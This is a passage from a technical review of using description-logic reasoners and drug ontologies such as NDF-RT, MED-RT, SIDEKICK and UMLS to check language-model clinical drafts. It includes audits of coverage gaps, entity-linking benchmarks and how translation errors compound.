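The symbol ≡ means that each side is a subclass of the other. With this axiom, the reasoner infers that albuterol is a beta2 agonist.

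*Automatic determination of anticoagulation status with NDF-RT* (Bodenreider, Mougin and Burgun, 2010) tried to identify which of 12 French patients with implanted defibrillators were taking drugs against blood clots. NDF-RT recorded that clopidogrel reduces platelet aggregation and described the class of platelet aggregation inhibitors by the same effect, but no reasoner could connect the two until the researchers turned the classes into definitions. The HermiT reasoner then identified eight of the nine patients on such drugs. An older set of classes in NDF-RT identified only six. It missed two patients on aspirin because it classified aspirin as a painkiller and an arthritis drug.

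The ninth patient's record listed the class "vitamin K antagonist" instead of a drug, and NDF-RT did not place that class under anticoagulants. Four of the 23 ingredients in the patients' prescriptions had no entry. One was fluindione, an anticoagulant that doctors prescribe in Europe but not in the United States, and the researchers had to substitute a similar drug by hand. Twelve patients are too few for a reliable error rate, but the researchers still found a missing concept, a missing relation and missing definitions.

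#### The full comparison

A larger study applied the method to all of NDF-RT's pharmacologic classes, using the version of November 3, 2014. By then NDF-RT also included an authoritative list from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) of which drugs belong to which classes. The researchers made two copies of the ontology and kept the FDA's list in only one. In the other, they turned the classes into definitions and ran HermiT to see how many memberships it could infer from the drugs' mechanisms, effects, structures and uses. They excluded combination products and any ingredient that RxNorm did not link to a clinical drug, leaving 1,308 drugs with at least one class.

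The FDA's list contained 1,396 direct memberships of drugs in classes. The reasoner inferred 825 of them (59%) and missed 571. It also inferred 300 memberships that were not on the list, for a total of 1,125. For half the drugs, the reasoner's classes matched the FDA's exactly. Another 23% had a class on the FDA's list but none from the reasoner.

Losartan, a blood pressure drug, was in this last group. The FDA lists it as an angiotensin 2 receptor blocker, a class that can harm a fetus. A constraint layer might therefore contain this rule:

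Pregnant ⊓ ∃prescribed.AngiotensinBlocker ⊑ PregnancyConflict

Suppose a draft recommends losartan for a pregnant patient. The reasoner puts the patient in Pregnant and in ∃prescribed.Losartan, but it cannot infer Losartan ⊑ AngiotensinBlocker from the 2014 data. Without that axiom, the rule against angiotensin blockers in pregnancy does not apply, and the draft passes. If someone enters the axiom by hand, the warning appears.

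The FDA's list amounts to 1,396 such entries, so loading it avoids the problem, but only for the drugs on it. With good definitions, the reasoner would classify a new drug as soon as somebody recorded its mechanism.

The failures came from the data rather than from HermiT. Lurasidone, a schizophrenia drug, should have been classified as an atypical antipsychotic, but the FDA's file recorded no properties for it. Ofloxacin, an antibiotic, failed because the definition of quinolone antibiotics required members to both treat and prevent infections, and ofloxacin's entry mentioned only treatment. The FDA listed eight drugs in the quinolone class, but the class had no members after the reasoner ran, so a rule about quinolones would not have applied to any of them.

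Bodenreider and colleagues had already encountered this problem with halofantrine, which treats malaria but is unsuitable for preventing it. They replaced the two relations in the class definitions with a broader one, "may treat or prevent". The same change would probably have fixed the problem for the quinolones.

Looser definitions cause a different problem by putting some drugs in extra classes. In the larger study, adding information about the diseases that drugs treat gave 46 more drugs an inferred class, but the number of exact matches with the FDA's list hardly rose. Citalopram, an antidepressant, had matched the list exactly as a serotonin reuptake inhibitor. With the added information it was also classified as a mood stabilizer, so any rule about mood stabilizers would have applied to it too.

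But some of the 300 extra memberships were correct. On the FDA's list, bupropion, another antidepressant, had only a chemical class, aminoketone. The reasoner correctly inferred from its mechanism that it is also a norepinephrine reuptake inhibitor, a class that a rule about drug interactions might depend on. Isosorbide, an angina drug, had no class on the list, and the reasoner correctly classified it as anti-anginal. The 59% therefore measures agreement between two incomplete sources, not the accuracy of either. A builder could load both the list and the definitions and ask a pharmacist to review the memberships where the two differ.

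These results describe data from 2014. NDF-RT had about 550 of these classes then, and its successor has 811, according to the Veterans Health Administration's *MEDRT Release Notes 2026.07.06* (2026). The July 2026 release added two classes and two mechanisms. A higher count makes missing concepts less likely, but it doesn't show whether the definitions have improved.

### Where contraindications come from

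MED-RT has four relations for contraindications. One, CI_with, links a drug ingredient to a disease or condition in which it is inadvisable. The other three link it to a mechanism of action, a physiologic effect or a chemical class that a second drug should not have. An entry that linked ciprofloxacin, an antibiotic, to myasthenia gravis, a disease that weakens the muscles, could become this axiom:

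∃prescribed.Ciprofloxacin ⊓ ∃hasCondition.MyastheniaGravis ⊑ ContraindicationWarning

A single entry about a mechanism covers every drug with that mechanism, but only if someone has recorded the mechanism for each drug. These entries would not have applied to lurasidone, whose mechanism was left blank. The only qualifier the U.S. Department of Veterans Affairs describes for these relations is the authority behind them. The format has no fields for severity, dose or duration, so a builder has to add them from another source.

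The number of contraindications in MED-RT is hard to establish because the release notes give the number of concepts but not the number of relations. The drug-repurposing study *Molecularly and clinically related drugs and diseases* extracted 2,230 drug–disease pairs from NDF-RT's CI_with relation in 2012, but only for the drugs and diseases on its own lists.

Ashhad, Mashkova and colleagues (2026) found that no existing resource covered contraindications comprehensively, and built *SIDEKICK*, a knowledge graph of drug effects and uses, partly to fill that gap. DeLuca, Matentzoglu and colleagues (2025) had published another collection of contraindications, *Medicines, Diseases, Indications, and Contraindications (MeDIC)*, two months earlier. PrimeKG, an older graph that combines 20 medical resources, takes its contraindications from the drug database DrugCentral. In *LABEL*, Rayeed, Stewart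 and Ma (2026) compared a sample of PrimeKG's contraindications with the official FDA drug labels.

| Collection | Contraindications | Origin | Published check |
|---|---|---|---|
| PrimeKG | 30,675 | DrugCentral | FDA labels name 22.9% of a sample |
| SIDEKICK | 12,874 (5,891 diseases, 4,047 signs and symptoms, 2,936 drugs) | A language model's reading of FDA labels | Experts checked side effects only |
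| MeDIC | 3,982 | A language model's reading of FDA labels | Reviewers checked a sample of indications only |

SIDEKICK and MeDIC draw on the same collection of labels, but SIDEKICK has about 50% more disease contraindications, possibly in part because its extraction prompt called for contraindications from every section of the label.

#### How SIDEKICK extracted them

Ashhad and colleagues started with 50,559 labels for human prescription drugs. Many describe the same product, so a program compared their "Adverse Reactions" sections and kept one label from each group of near-duplicates, which left 18,500. This avoids a lot of computation, but two labels can list the same side effects and different contraindications. If a manufacturer added a contraindication and changed nothing else, the program might have discarded the label that included it.

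Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025, read each drug label and listed the drug's indications, contraindications and side effects. Language models also sorted the results into categories and helped match diseases to standard terms in MONDO, signs and symptoms to terms in the Human Phenotype Ontology, and drugs to terms in RxNorm. The resulting graph has no separate type of contraindication for allergies or for patient groups, such as pregnant women or children. Ashhad and colleagues acknowledge that they had trouble matching patient groups to standard terms, and that this limits reasoning about who should not take a drug.

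When the program found no match for a disease, it assigned MONDO's top class, "disease or disorder". This placeholder is harmless in a list for human readers, but in an axiom it would mean that the drug is contraindicated for anyone with any disease. A builder therefore has to remove such entries before turning the list into axioms.

Two experts checked 980 of SIDEKICK's side effects, taken from 50 labels, and judged that the standard term matched the phrase the model had extracted in 948 cases (96.7%). They did not assess contraindications, and this kind of check can't detect side effects that the model failed to extract. The researchers also ran the ELK reasoner on the part of the graph that fits into OWL 2 EL and found that part consistent. Consistency is weak evidence that the graph is correct, as it is for a language model's claims, because a wrong contraindication will rarely contradict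 anything else in the graph.

SIDEKICK preserves the source of each entry. Every contraindication links to the label it came from, so a pharmacist who doubts a warning can check the label.

#### Conditions that disappear

MeDIC's builders describe an extraction error that matters a good deal for logic. A label may warn against drug X in patients who have disease Y and also have some further feature Z. The correct axiom has three conditions:

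∃prescribed.X ⊓ ∃hasCondition.Y ⊓ ∃hasCondition.Z ⊑ ContraindicationWarning

If the language model drops the condition Z, the warning applies to everyone with Y who takes X. When X is a standard treatment for Y, the database then lists X as both indicated and contraindicated for Y. Dropping a condition makes an axiom stronger, so this error produces false warnings rather than missed ones.

The reviewers found the results fully satisfactory for 96 of 100 sampled indication texts, but DeLuca and colleagues give no comparable figure for contraindications. They also published an expanded list, which extends each contraindication for a disease to all of its subtypes in MONDO. This raised the total from 3,982 to about 248,000, and they warn against reading the added entries as statements from a label. A description logic reasoner would make the same inferences automatically from MONDO's hierarchy,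 so a builder who loads only the original list would still get the added contraindications, but without the warning.

#### What counts as a contraindication

The 22.9% in PrimeKG's row probably doesn't mean that three-quarters of the entries are false. Rayeed and colleagues searched the labels of 472 drugs for 1,416 contraindications and the same number of indications. They found only 23.7% of the indications, even though a label has to list the uses that the FDA has approved. Much of the mismatch seems to come from wording, because PrimeKG often records a subtype, such as adult-onset myasthenia gravis, where the label has only "myasthenia gravis".

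The label section headed "Contraindications" listed 2.6% of the sampled contraindications. To check whether the search had missed rewordings, four people read the section for 50 of the conditions the search had not found. In 45 of the 49 cases where a majority agreed, the condition was absent. Most of the conditions that labels did mention were in other sections, such as warnings and precautions. Among the matching sentences that people read, more than 80% were warnings or precautions, and only about 10% were outright prohibitions.

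An entry in PrimeKG may therefore mean "never give this drug" or "watch the patient's kidneys". A constraint layer that blocked orders on all 30,675 entries would stop a great deal of ordinary treatment, and one built only from the formal "Contraindications" section would miss most of the cautions. Someone has to grade the entries by severity, because none of the three collections includes grades.

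### One language model checking another

A constraint layer is meant to catch a language model's errors, but if its axioms come from SIDEKICK or MeDIC, it partly checks one model against another, because language models extracted the facts in both graphs. *MEDAKA* (2025) describes a third graph of this type, which takes contraindications and dosage guidelines from drug leaflets.

How much this matters depends on whether the two models make the same mistakes. Suppose the model that drafts treatment plans overlooks 5% of contraindications, and the model that read the labels also missed 5%. If the errors are independent, both models miss 0.25% of contraindications, or one in 400. If they miss the same ones, the figure stays at 5% and the check catches none of the first model's omissions. For two models trained on similar text, the figure will probably be somewhere in between.

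There is some reason to expect less overlap than the shared technology suggests, because the extracting model has the label in front of it, whereas the drafting model may be working from memory. Rayeed and colleagues tested both situations with small open models. From memory, five versions of Qwen2.5, a model family from 2024, chose the right contraindication out of five options 22% to 27% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The two largest versions got about half of the indications right. When three small models were given a passage that named the right disease, their accuracy rose by 14 percentage points for contraindications and 11 for indications. They could use a written safety fact about as well as any other, but seemed not to have learned many. Current frontier models are far more capable, so these percentages don't apply to them, but they probably also do better when reading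 a fact than when recalling it.

Extraction also happens only once per label, while drafting happens for every patient. A hospital could pay pharmacists to check the extracted contraindications for its few hundred most common drugs against the labels, then reuse the corrected axioms in all later checks. Without such a review, a reasoner's proof shows only that its verdict follows from what a language model extracted.

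### Interaction lists that disagree

Drug interactions have attracted more audits than contraindications, and the audits show that lists of interactions disagree with each other. Peters, Bahr and Bodenreider (2015) compared two public sources in *Evaluating drug-drug interaction information in NDF-RT and DrugBank*. After matching drug names through RxNorm, they found 9,392 interacting pairs in NDF-RT and 11,552 in DrugBank, a research database. Only 2,801 pairs were in both.

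They then tested the lists on 360 critical interactions chosen by an expert panel and on a year of prescriptions from the Washington, D.C. area, which contained 35.5 million pairs of drugs prescribed together. Their figures also show what would happen if a constraint layer combined the two lists.

| When the system warns | Critical interactions it covers, of 360 | Warnings in the prescription data |
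|---|---|---|
| The pair is in NDF-RT | 207 (58%) | 808,285 |
| The pair is in DrugBank | 211 (59%) | 1,170,693 |
| The pair is in both | 146 (41%) | 382,833 |
| The pair is in either | 272 (76%) | 1,596,145 |

Combining the lists covers more of the dangerous pairs, but it nearly doubles the number of warnings compared with NDF-RT alone, and clinicians tend to dismiss warnings when there are too many. The combined list still misses 88 critical interactions. NDF-RT had only one of the 23 drugs that the panel listed as dangerous with irinotecan, a cancer drug. Multum, a commercial source, covered 91% of the 360.

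Newer comparisons have found similar disagreement. *Drug-drug interactions with oral anticoagulants* compared three databases in use in Switzerland and found 2,496 interactions for six drugs, of which 13.2% were in all three databases and 63.8% in only one. Databases also differ on severity. *Screening for severe drug-drug interactions in patients with multiple sclerosis* found 110 interactions that were rated mild in one database and severe in another. Disagreement may be greatest for herbal medicines. *Herbal medicine use disclosure, database-flagged potential herb-drug interactions* reports that only two of 120 possible interactions were in all four databases it compared.

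*Drug dosage modifications in 24 million in-patient prescriptions covering eight years*, a Danish analysis of hospital prescriptions, collected about 2.56 million drug interactions from 15 sources and also found little overlap between them. It attributes this partly to the sources' different purposes, so not all of the disagreement is error. Some sources cover a single disease, such as HIV, and others include possible interactions that matter mainly to researchers. When a pair of drugs appears on one list but not another, the second list may have a gap or the first may have a false alarm, and comparing the lists isn't enough to tell which.

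A pair of drugs alone is also a poor basis for an axiom. Banda, Beyan and colleagues, in *A Minimum Representation of Potential Drug-Drug Interaction Knowledge and Evidence*, propose ten items that every record of an interaction should cover, including its mechanism, its consequences and the circumstances that change the risk. In their example, taking warfarin with an anti-inflammatory painkiller can cause bleeding, but only if the painkiller reaches the bloodstream, so a rule without that condition could warn about a skin gel. The proposal also requires the record to say so when nobody knows how often the combination causes harm. A program can then distinguish a question that researchers have not answered from one that the record's editors never considered.

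NDF-RT's interaction list also shows the risk of outdated content. The department stopped providing it in November 2014, while several medication apps were relying on it. An app with a saved copy could have kept checking prescriptions without any error message, but it would have missed every interaction discovered later. A constraint layer should record the date of every source it uses and, when a source is old, treat its age as a reason to doubt that a prescription is safe just because no warning appears.

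### Loops in the UMLS

Most of the failures so far come from gaps, but the UMLS, which links the names and codes of different medical vocabularies, is a clear example of a source of false conclusions. In *Pruning Cycles in UMLS Metathesaurus* (2024), Wallace, Bajracharya and colleagues searched it for every diagnosis more specific than "nervous system disorder". The results wrongly included heart failure, burn injury and renal dysplasia, a malformation of the kidney.

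The cause was a set of loops in the hierarchy. The UMLS marks some concepts as narrower than others, and a program can follow these links from a broad concept down to all of its special cases. This works only if the links never lead back to their starting point. In the UMLS, "deafness" was narrower than "hearing problem", which is right, but "hearing problem" was also narrower than "deafness". If a builder translates both links into axioms, the result is:

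- Deafness ⊑ HearingProblem
- HearingProblem ⊑ Deafness

If two axioms make "deafness" and "hearing problem" subclasses of each other, they entail that the two classes are identical. When a record mentions a mild hearing problem, the reasoner will then mark the claim "this patient is deaf" as supported. A consistency test won't reveal the mistake, because the two axioms are consistent with each other. Longer loops cause more errors, because every class on the loop becomes identical to every other and gains the subclasses of all the others.

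Wallace and colleagues searched for loops reachable from 1,404 common clinical concepts and found 15,896 with up to six intermediate steps. To remove them, they asked GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, about each link in both directions, for instance whether deafness is a kind of hearing problem and whether a hearing problem is a kind of deafness. They deleted a link if the answers showed that it pointed the wrong way. This left 5,211 loops, a reduction of about two-thirds. Many longer loops disappeared along with the short ones because they shared a faulty link.

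The researchers work for Franz Inc., which sells the database software they used. They did not report how many of the deletions a clinician would have approved. A newer model would probably judge the links better, but deleting a correct link by mistake would still create a gap, so this method can replace a false verdict with no verdict.

Builders can avoid most of the problem by using the UMLS only to match codes between vocabularies and taking the hierarchy from a single vocabulary. They can also test for loops automatically by checking whether the reasoner infers that differently named classes are equivalent. If no editor intended an equivalence, at least one of the axioms behind it is probably wrong, and a justification will list the candidates.

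## Measurements of the step from free text to logic

Even an ontology without gaps or false axioms can give a wrong verdict if the program that translates the text into logic makes a mistake. The reasoner's conclusions are guaranteed to be true only for a patient who fits every axiom and fact it was given. If one of those facts is wrong, the proof can be valid and its conclusion still false for the actual patient.

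### One sentence on its way into logic

Suppose patient6 has atrial fibrillation, and the record mentions drugs against blood clots only once, in a doctor's note: "no longer on warfarin; father had a stroke". A language model drafts a summary with the claim that the patient takes an anticoagulant. Before a reasoner can check this, a program has to translate the note. A good translation would be:

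- tookInPast(patient6, drug6) and Warfarin(drug6): patient6 used to take warfarin.
- {patient6} ⊓ ∃takes.Warfarin ⊑ ⊥: patient6 does not take warfarin now.
- hasFather(patient6, father6) and PastStroke(father6): the patient's father has had a stroke.

The second line is necessary because, under the open-world assumption, the first line alone is not enough to determine whether someone who took warfarin in the past is still taking it.

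| Step | What the program has to get right | A possible slip |
|---|---|---|
| Claim extraction | The sentence contains two claims, one about a drug and one about a stroke | The program keeps only the claim about the stroke |
| Entity linking | "Stroke" means a stroke in the brain | The program links it to heat stroke |
| Negation | "No longer" applies to the warfarin and not to the stroke | The patient takes warfarin, or the father never had a stroke |
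| Time | The patient took warfarin once and has stopped | The patient has never taken warfarin |
| Whose condition it is | The father had the stroke | The patient had the stroke |

If the program misses "no longer", it enters takes(patient6, drug6). The ontology contains two true axioms, Warfarin ⊑ Anticoagulant and ∃takes.Anticoagulant ⊑ Anticoagulated. The reasoner therefore proves that patient6 belongs to Anticoagulated and marks the draft's claim as supported. Three of the four statements in the justification are true. A consistency test also finds no error, because many people with atrial fibrillation take warfarin. The summary passes, although the patient may have no protection against clots.

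The correct translation would have led to the verdict "undetermined", because the patient could have switched to another anticoagulant. That verdict would have given someone a reason to ask about a switch. The language model's draft has to go through the same five steps, so there are two chances to make each mistake.

### How well programs link phrases to concepts

*SNOMED CT entity linking challenge* (Davidson, Hardman and colleagues, 2025) describes a public benchmark for entity linking and the competition it was made for, which ended in 2024. Six annotators with clinical backgrounds marked 74,808 phrases in 272 hospital discharge notes and linked each one to a SNOMED CT concept. The score for each concept is the number of characters that both the program and the annotators marked, divided by the number that either marked. If the annotators marked "CT head" and the program marked only "CT",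 two of seven characters match, and the score is 0.29. The final score is the average over all concepts, so a rare disease counts as much as a common one.

The winning system scored 0.42, or about 0.62 when common concepts counted for more. Agreement between annotators was 0.85 on a similar measure that ignores exact phrase boundaries, and the organizers treat this as the ceiling. Some of the disagreement is hard to avoid. Annotators linked "stable" and a few similar phrases to five different concepts, including "patient's condition stable" and "symptom not changed". None of the three winning systems ever got "symptom not changed" right.

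The best system on the benchmark in October 2026 scored 0.54, compared with 0.46 for a program based on the 2024 winner's approach. In *SNO-PI*, Songsiritat (2026) measured where the best system loses accuracy. On test notes, it proposed 94% of the phrases that annotators had marked. Its search then put the right concept among ten candidates 97% of the time overall, but only 77% of the time for concepts with no examples in the training notes. The last stage, which picks a candidate or rejects them all, was correct in 86% of cases for concepts with training examples and 69% for those without. Most medical concepts have no examples, since the annotated notes cover only about 3% of the 219,000 eligible concepts. *Metadata harmonization from biological datasets with language models* reports a larger gap for GPT-2, a language model from 2019. After training on a list of cancer terms, it standardized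 at least 90% of the terms in its dictionary and at most 17% of those outside it.

The benchmark counts every wrong concept equally, but some mistakes affect a reasoner's conclusions more than others. In Songsiritat's example, a program links "staghorn calculus", a large branching kidney stone, to the broader concept "renal calculus" and scores zero. Everything the reasoner infers from the broader concept is still true, so the mistake only loses information. In a negated phrase, however, the same mistake turns "no staghorn calculus" into "no renal calculus", which could be false because the patient may well have an ordinary kidney stone.

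#### Language models that write the codes themselves

A developer could skip the specialized software and ask a general language model for the codes. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (Born, Kambhatla and colleagues, 2026) tested this with GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the same discharge notes. Opus 4.6 did best. Given the exact phrases to code, it returned the expected code for 45% of them. Another 14% of its codes did not exist in the current US edition of SNOMED CT, and the remaining 41% or so were real codes for other concepts.

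Invented codes are easier to detect than real codes for the wrong disease, which pass both a check-digit test and an automated lookup in the current SNOMED CT release. Every SNOMED CT code ends in a check digit that depends on the other digits, and most invented codes fail that test. The lookup catches the rest and also identifies the roughly 4% of codes that have been retired.

The 41% probably overstates how often the models misunderstood the text. Born and colleagues used software from their employer, Emtelligent, to produce many of the reference answers, so a sensible code that differs from the software's choice counts as an error. Emtelligent sells a competing system, and they acknowledge that this method favours their own product. Newer models have also come out since the study.

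When the models chose from five candidates found by a search program instead of writing the codes themselves, they invented almost no codes. But the best model found only 25% of the mentions in the notes, compared with 55% when it wrote the codes itself. Born and colleagues searched only the concepts' full official names and did not tune the search. Songsiritat's search also covers synonyms and phrases from annotated notes, and it did far better, so choosing from a list still looks like the better design.

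The phrases that led to the most invented codes were mostly short laboratory abbreviations, such as MCV and RDW. Expanding abbreviations before linking may help, but the results depend heavily on the text. In *End-to-end pipeline for automated heart failure diagnosis*, Tang, Verket and colleagues (2026) report that their program expanded 96.1% of abbreviations correctly in one English test set and 64.5% in another, which had more than 380 different abbreviations in 302 snippets. Their linking step had an F1 score of 78.8% on clinical notes and 47.0% on a set of research abstracts. Three cardiologists rated a sample of links from German notes and called most of them complete matches, but for body structures and procedures they agreed with each other only a little more often than chance.

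#### An 88% result and what it measures

García-Barragán, Sakor and colleagues (2024), in *NSSC*, report a much higher figure, 88.3% accuracy, for a system that links terms from Spanish breast cancer notes to the UMLS. A search program finds candidates, and GPT-4 picks among them or translates the term into English for another search. BioFalcon, an earlier system that relies on matching text, reached 55.0%.

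The test used 438 different terms that annotators had picked out of the notes and labeled with categories such as "surgery" or "cancer location", so the score doesn't measure how well the system finds terms. The researchers also chose the system's settings on the same 438 terms, which tends to inflate the score. Their formula counts how many of the correct codes the system returned but doesn't penalize wrong ones, whereas a constraint layer would treat each extra wrong code as a fact about the patient.

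Accuracy depended heavily on the choice of language model. GPT-3.5, given a prompt with a few examples, was 44% accurate, worse than the 54% from always taking the search program's top result. GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning was twice as accurate as GPT-3.5 but cost almost 100 times as much.

#### Slang and missing words

A phrase may also have no counterpart in the vocabulary, and a program that finds no match usually drops the phrase. *Neuro-symbolic LLM Integration in Clinical Medicine*, a review by Gorenshtein, Omar and colleagues (2026), reports that a system for liver disease failed to link "liver gunk" to any concept. The review lists linking errors as a failure in seven of 21 studies.

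One remedy is to add words. The same review describes how Lee and colleagues used a language model to expand RadLex, a radiology vocabulary, from 40,000 to 55,000 terms. Its lexical coverage, roughly the share of the language in radiology reports that the vocabulary contains, rose from 75% to 85.6%, closing about two-fifths of the gap. The terms still missing are probably rarer, so covering them would take more work per report. A longer word list also helps only with recognition. The reasoner can't infer anything from new terms without axioms.

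### What a perfect linking score would leave out

None of the benchmark scores measures the kind of mistake that led the reasoner to a wrong conclusion about patient6. To keep the task simple, Davidson and colleagues had annotators ignore negation and time, so "no internal hemorrhage" links to the concept for a hemorrhage. Conditions in the family history also link to the plain concept, so a system with a perfect score would link "father had a stroke" to the same concept as "patient had a stroke". It would not link "warfarin", because the benchmark covers only findings, procedures and body structures.

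This is reasonable for a linking benchmark, since the phrase does mention a stroke. But before a constraint layer turns a link into a fact, a separate step must decide whether the condition is present, when it was present and who has it. Developers have to measure that step on its own. Mixing up the two tasks causes errors even in research. When Born and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 remove bad links from their reference data, it sometimes deleted correct ones because the phrase was negated, as in "no vomiting".

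### Language models and description logic

A language model that translates notes into axioms has to write correct logic. *Can Large Language Models Understand DL-Lite Ontologies?* (Wang, Qi and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the models of that time could. GPT-4o distinguished correct axioms from corrupted ones with F1 scores between 88% and 100%. The models sometimes accepted axioms that applied an operation for relations to a class, but this matters little in practice because ordinary software can reject badly formed axioms.

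The models had more trouble with chains of negative inclusions, where one axiom puts a class inside a second class and another axiom excludes a third class from the second. For example, "every amoxicillin product is a penicillin" and "no macrolide is a penicillin" together entail that no amoxicillin product is a macrolide. The models often missed such conclusions or explained them wrongly, and instructions and examples in the prompt helped only a little. A constraint layer needs these inferences because they are the ones that produce contradictions.

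The models also failed completely on the two largest sets of facts, which exceeded their input limits. Current models accept much longer texts, but length was not the only difficulty. When the researchers gave GPT-4o another set in ten parts, it answered none of 14 queries fully correctly.

Yang, Chen and Sattler (2026), in *Large Language Model for OWL Proofs*, set a harder task. They took 350 conclusions that follow from SNOMED CT and 70 from each of two other ontologies. For each conclusion, they gave a model the necessary axioms mixed with irrelevant ones. The model had to select the necessary axioms, simplify them and write a proof, and software checked each step. The strongest model was OpenAI's o4-mini (2025). With equal numbers of relevant and irrelevant axioms from SNOMED CT, it selected almost exactly the right ones, and about 74% of all its attempts were fully correct proofs in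 the required format. With 20 irrelevant axioms for each relevant one, the share of correct proofs fell to about 35%.

The model did well on long chains of "every A is a B, every B is a C". It did worse when the proof went through a relation, such as inferring that someone with a prescription for amoxicillin has a prescription for a penicillin, which is the main step in the allergy check. Translating the axioms into English changed its performance by less than 8%, so the notation was not much of an obstacle. The model was also good at detecting when necessary axioms were missing, with an F1 score of about 0.93.

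Newer models are much better at formal proofs, so these weaknesses may already be smaller. Even so, there is little reason to have a language model do the reasoning. SNOMED CT has more than 350,000 axioms, and a reasoner can use all of them without irrelevant ones affecting its conclusions. Language models are more useful for translating free text into logic, which a reasoner can't do.

### How the losses multiply

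A check succeeds only if every step succeeds. Suppose a set of drafts contains 1,000 errors that a complete ontology with a perfect translation would catch. The following rates are illustrative, not measured, and assume that the steps fail independently.

| Step | Assumed success rate | Errors still catchable |
|---|---|---|
| The program extracts the claim | 90% | 900 |
| It maps the extracted claim correctly | 85% | 765 |
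| The ontology contains the necessary rule | 60% | 459 |

The constraint layer catches about 46% of the errors, although no single step seems to perform very badly. Missing rules, the coverage gaps that audits of ontologies have found, cause it to miss 306 errors, more than extraction and mapping combined. Perfect mapping would raise the share of errors caught to only 54%, while increasing rule coverage from 60% to 90% would raise it to 69%.

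Independence is a strong assumption. An unusual drug may have a name that the program can't match and also lack a rule, so both failures affect the same error. If the failures overlapped as much as possible, the layer would catch 60% of the errors. In the opposite case, where the rules exist mainly for claims that the translation loses, it would catch 36.5%.

Checks that depend on two translated statements do worse. To detect a conflict between an allergy and a prescription that are both in free text, the program has to extract and map both. With the same rates, it catches only about 35% of such conflicts.

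Mapping errors also affect correct claims. If each claim independently has an 85% chance of being mapped correctly, the chance that all 20 claims extracted from a draft are mapped correctly is 0.85²⁰, or about 4%. Most of the wrong mappings would probably not affect any rule, but some would cause false warnings.

### Ways to reduce translation errors

Developers can avoid much of the translation by having the language model fill in structured fields instead of writing prose. For patient6, the fields might be "drug: warfarin", "status: stopped" and "person: patient". A program can then turn each combination into logic with a fixed template and look up the code, so the model doesn't have to write it. The model can still choose the wrong status. If it also writes a paragraph for the clinician, that paragraph may not match the fields, so it is safer to generate the paragraph from them. Structured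 fields work for drafts but not for old notes, which doctors have written in their own words.

A more cautious option is to wait until the clinician enters an order and check only its codes against the coded record, as existing allergy alerts do. This removes the extraction and mapping steps from the calculation, leaving only the losses from missing rules and missing data. However, the check doesn't cover advice in the draft that never becomes an order. It also can't use facts found only in notes, which contain up to 80% of patient data according to an estimate cited by Tang and colleagues.

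Another possibility is to translate the text with two different systems and compare the results. If each is wrong 15% of the time and their errors are independent, both are wrong in only about 2% of cases, and they disagree in at least a quarter of cases, which a person could review. But real systems tend to fail on the same material. The three winners of the linking competition had difficulty with largely the same concepts, and a majority vote among them raised the score only from 0.42 to 0.44. Comparison can still detect errors when both systems fail, because they may fail differently. Born and colleagues found that the three language models had trouble with the same abbreviations but invented different codes for them. Comparison helps less with a missed "no longer", since two systems that overlook it will produce the same wrong fact. Translating the logic back into English would expose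 the error if the clinician saw "patient6 takes warfarin" next to the original note.

Finally, the program can abstain when it is unsure. Songsiritat's system has a "none of these" option for each phrase, and training penalizes a wrong concept more than an unnecessary abstention. It correctly rejected 92% of the candidate phrases that annotators had not linked. Tang and colleagues' program expands an abbreviation only if the surrounding text is similar enough to known examples. They varied the required similarity, and their results on the harder set of abbreviations show that abstention can have large drawbacks.

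| Required similarity | Abbreviations the program expanded | Expansions that were correct | Correct expansions as a share of all abbreviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 98.7% | 65.4% | 64.5% |
| 0.4 | 75.2% | 69.7% | 52.4% |
| 0.5 | 38.8% | 76.1% | 29.5% |
| 0.6 | 11.7% | 85.9% | 10.0% |

At a similarity of 0.5, the program gave no answer for more than 60% of the abbreviations, and about a quarter of its remaining answers were wrong. Abstention therefore needs a confidence measure that predicts errors better than this one did. The constraint layer must also show clinicians which statements it could not translate, because a draft with no warnings looks the same whether the program checked every sentence or skipped half of them.

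## Experiments with complete checking pipelines

Running a whole pipeline on clinical text and counting the errors that get through is a more direct test than multiplying the error rates of separate steps. No experiment described here does exactly this. One uses an OWL reasoner outside medicine, while the medical experiments use simpler rule systems or have the language model write the rules.

### An OWL reasoner and four sentences about engines

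The engine prototype by Magaña Vsevolodovna and Monti is the closest match to the proposal. Its ontology has eight classes, including oil engines, electric engines, batteries and pistons. In the published evaluation, four sentences went through the classifier and the HermiT reasoner.

| Sentence | Reasoner's result |
|---|---|
| Battery causes failure of oil engine | Inconsistent |
| Piston causes failure of oil engine | Consistent |
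| Motor causes failure of electric engine | Consistent |
| Battery does not cause failure of electric engine | Inconsistent |

All four results are as intended, but a checker that got one sentence in five wrong would still get all four right about 41% of the time. The sentences also resemble the templates used to generate the classifier's training data, so they are about as easy as test sentences can be.

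The researchers simulated the revised answers by hand, so the experiment did not test whether a language model can correct itself after a rejection. They report "significant improvements" in factual accuracy but did not measure accuracy with and without the check.

The axioms they quote as examples would not even be enough for the two rejections. One of them amounts to this:

Battery ⊑ ∃causesFailure.ElectricEngine

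Under the axiom, every battery causes the failure of some electric engine. The open-world assumption allows that the battery might also cause an oil engine to fail, so the first sentence in the table is consistent with the axiom. Rejecting it requires a negative statement in the ontology, such as Battery ⊓ ∃causesFailure.OilEngine ⊑ ⊥. Rejecting the last sentence requires a recorded fact that this particular battery causes this particular engine to fail. The prototype's code presumably contains something of the kind. Writing out every impossible combination is easy with eight classes, but a medical ontology has hundreds of thousands.

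### Putting the axioms in the prompt

Babaei Giglou, Burbach and colleagues, in *Beyond Statistical Parroting*, gave language models an ontology but did not check their answers with a reasoner. They used the Pizza Ontology, a well-known teaching example with 100 classes and about 800 axioms. Six open models answered 51 questions with and without the ontology in the prompt. One question was whether a four-cheese pizza counts as a cheese pizza.

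The score for an answer was its cosine similarity to a reference answer. A separate model turns each text into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and the score is high if the two vectors point in a similar direction. The table gives average scores for three of the six models. RDF/XML and functional syntax are two ways of writing the same axioms.

| Model | Question only | With the ontology in RDF/XML | With the ontology in functional syntax |
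|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 39.7 | 34.7 | 29.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 45.7 | 60.3 | 50.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 46.4 | 55.2 | 39.7 |

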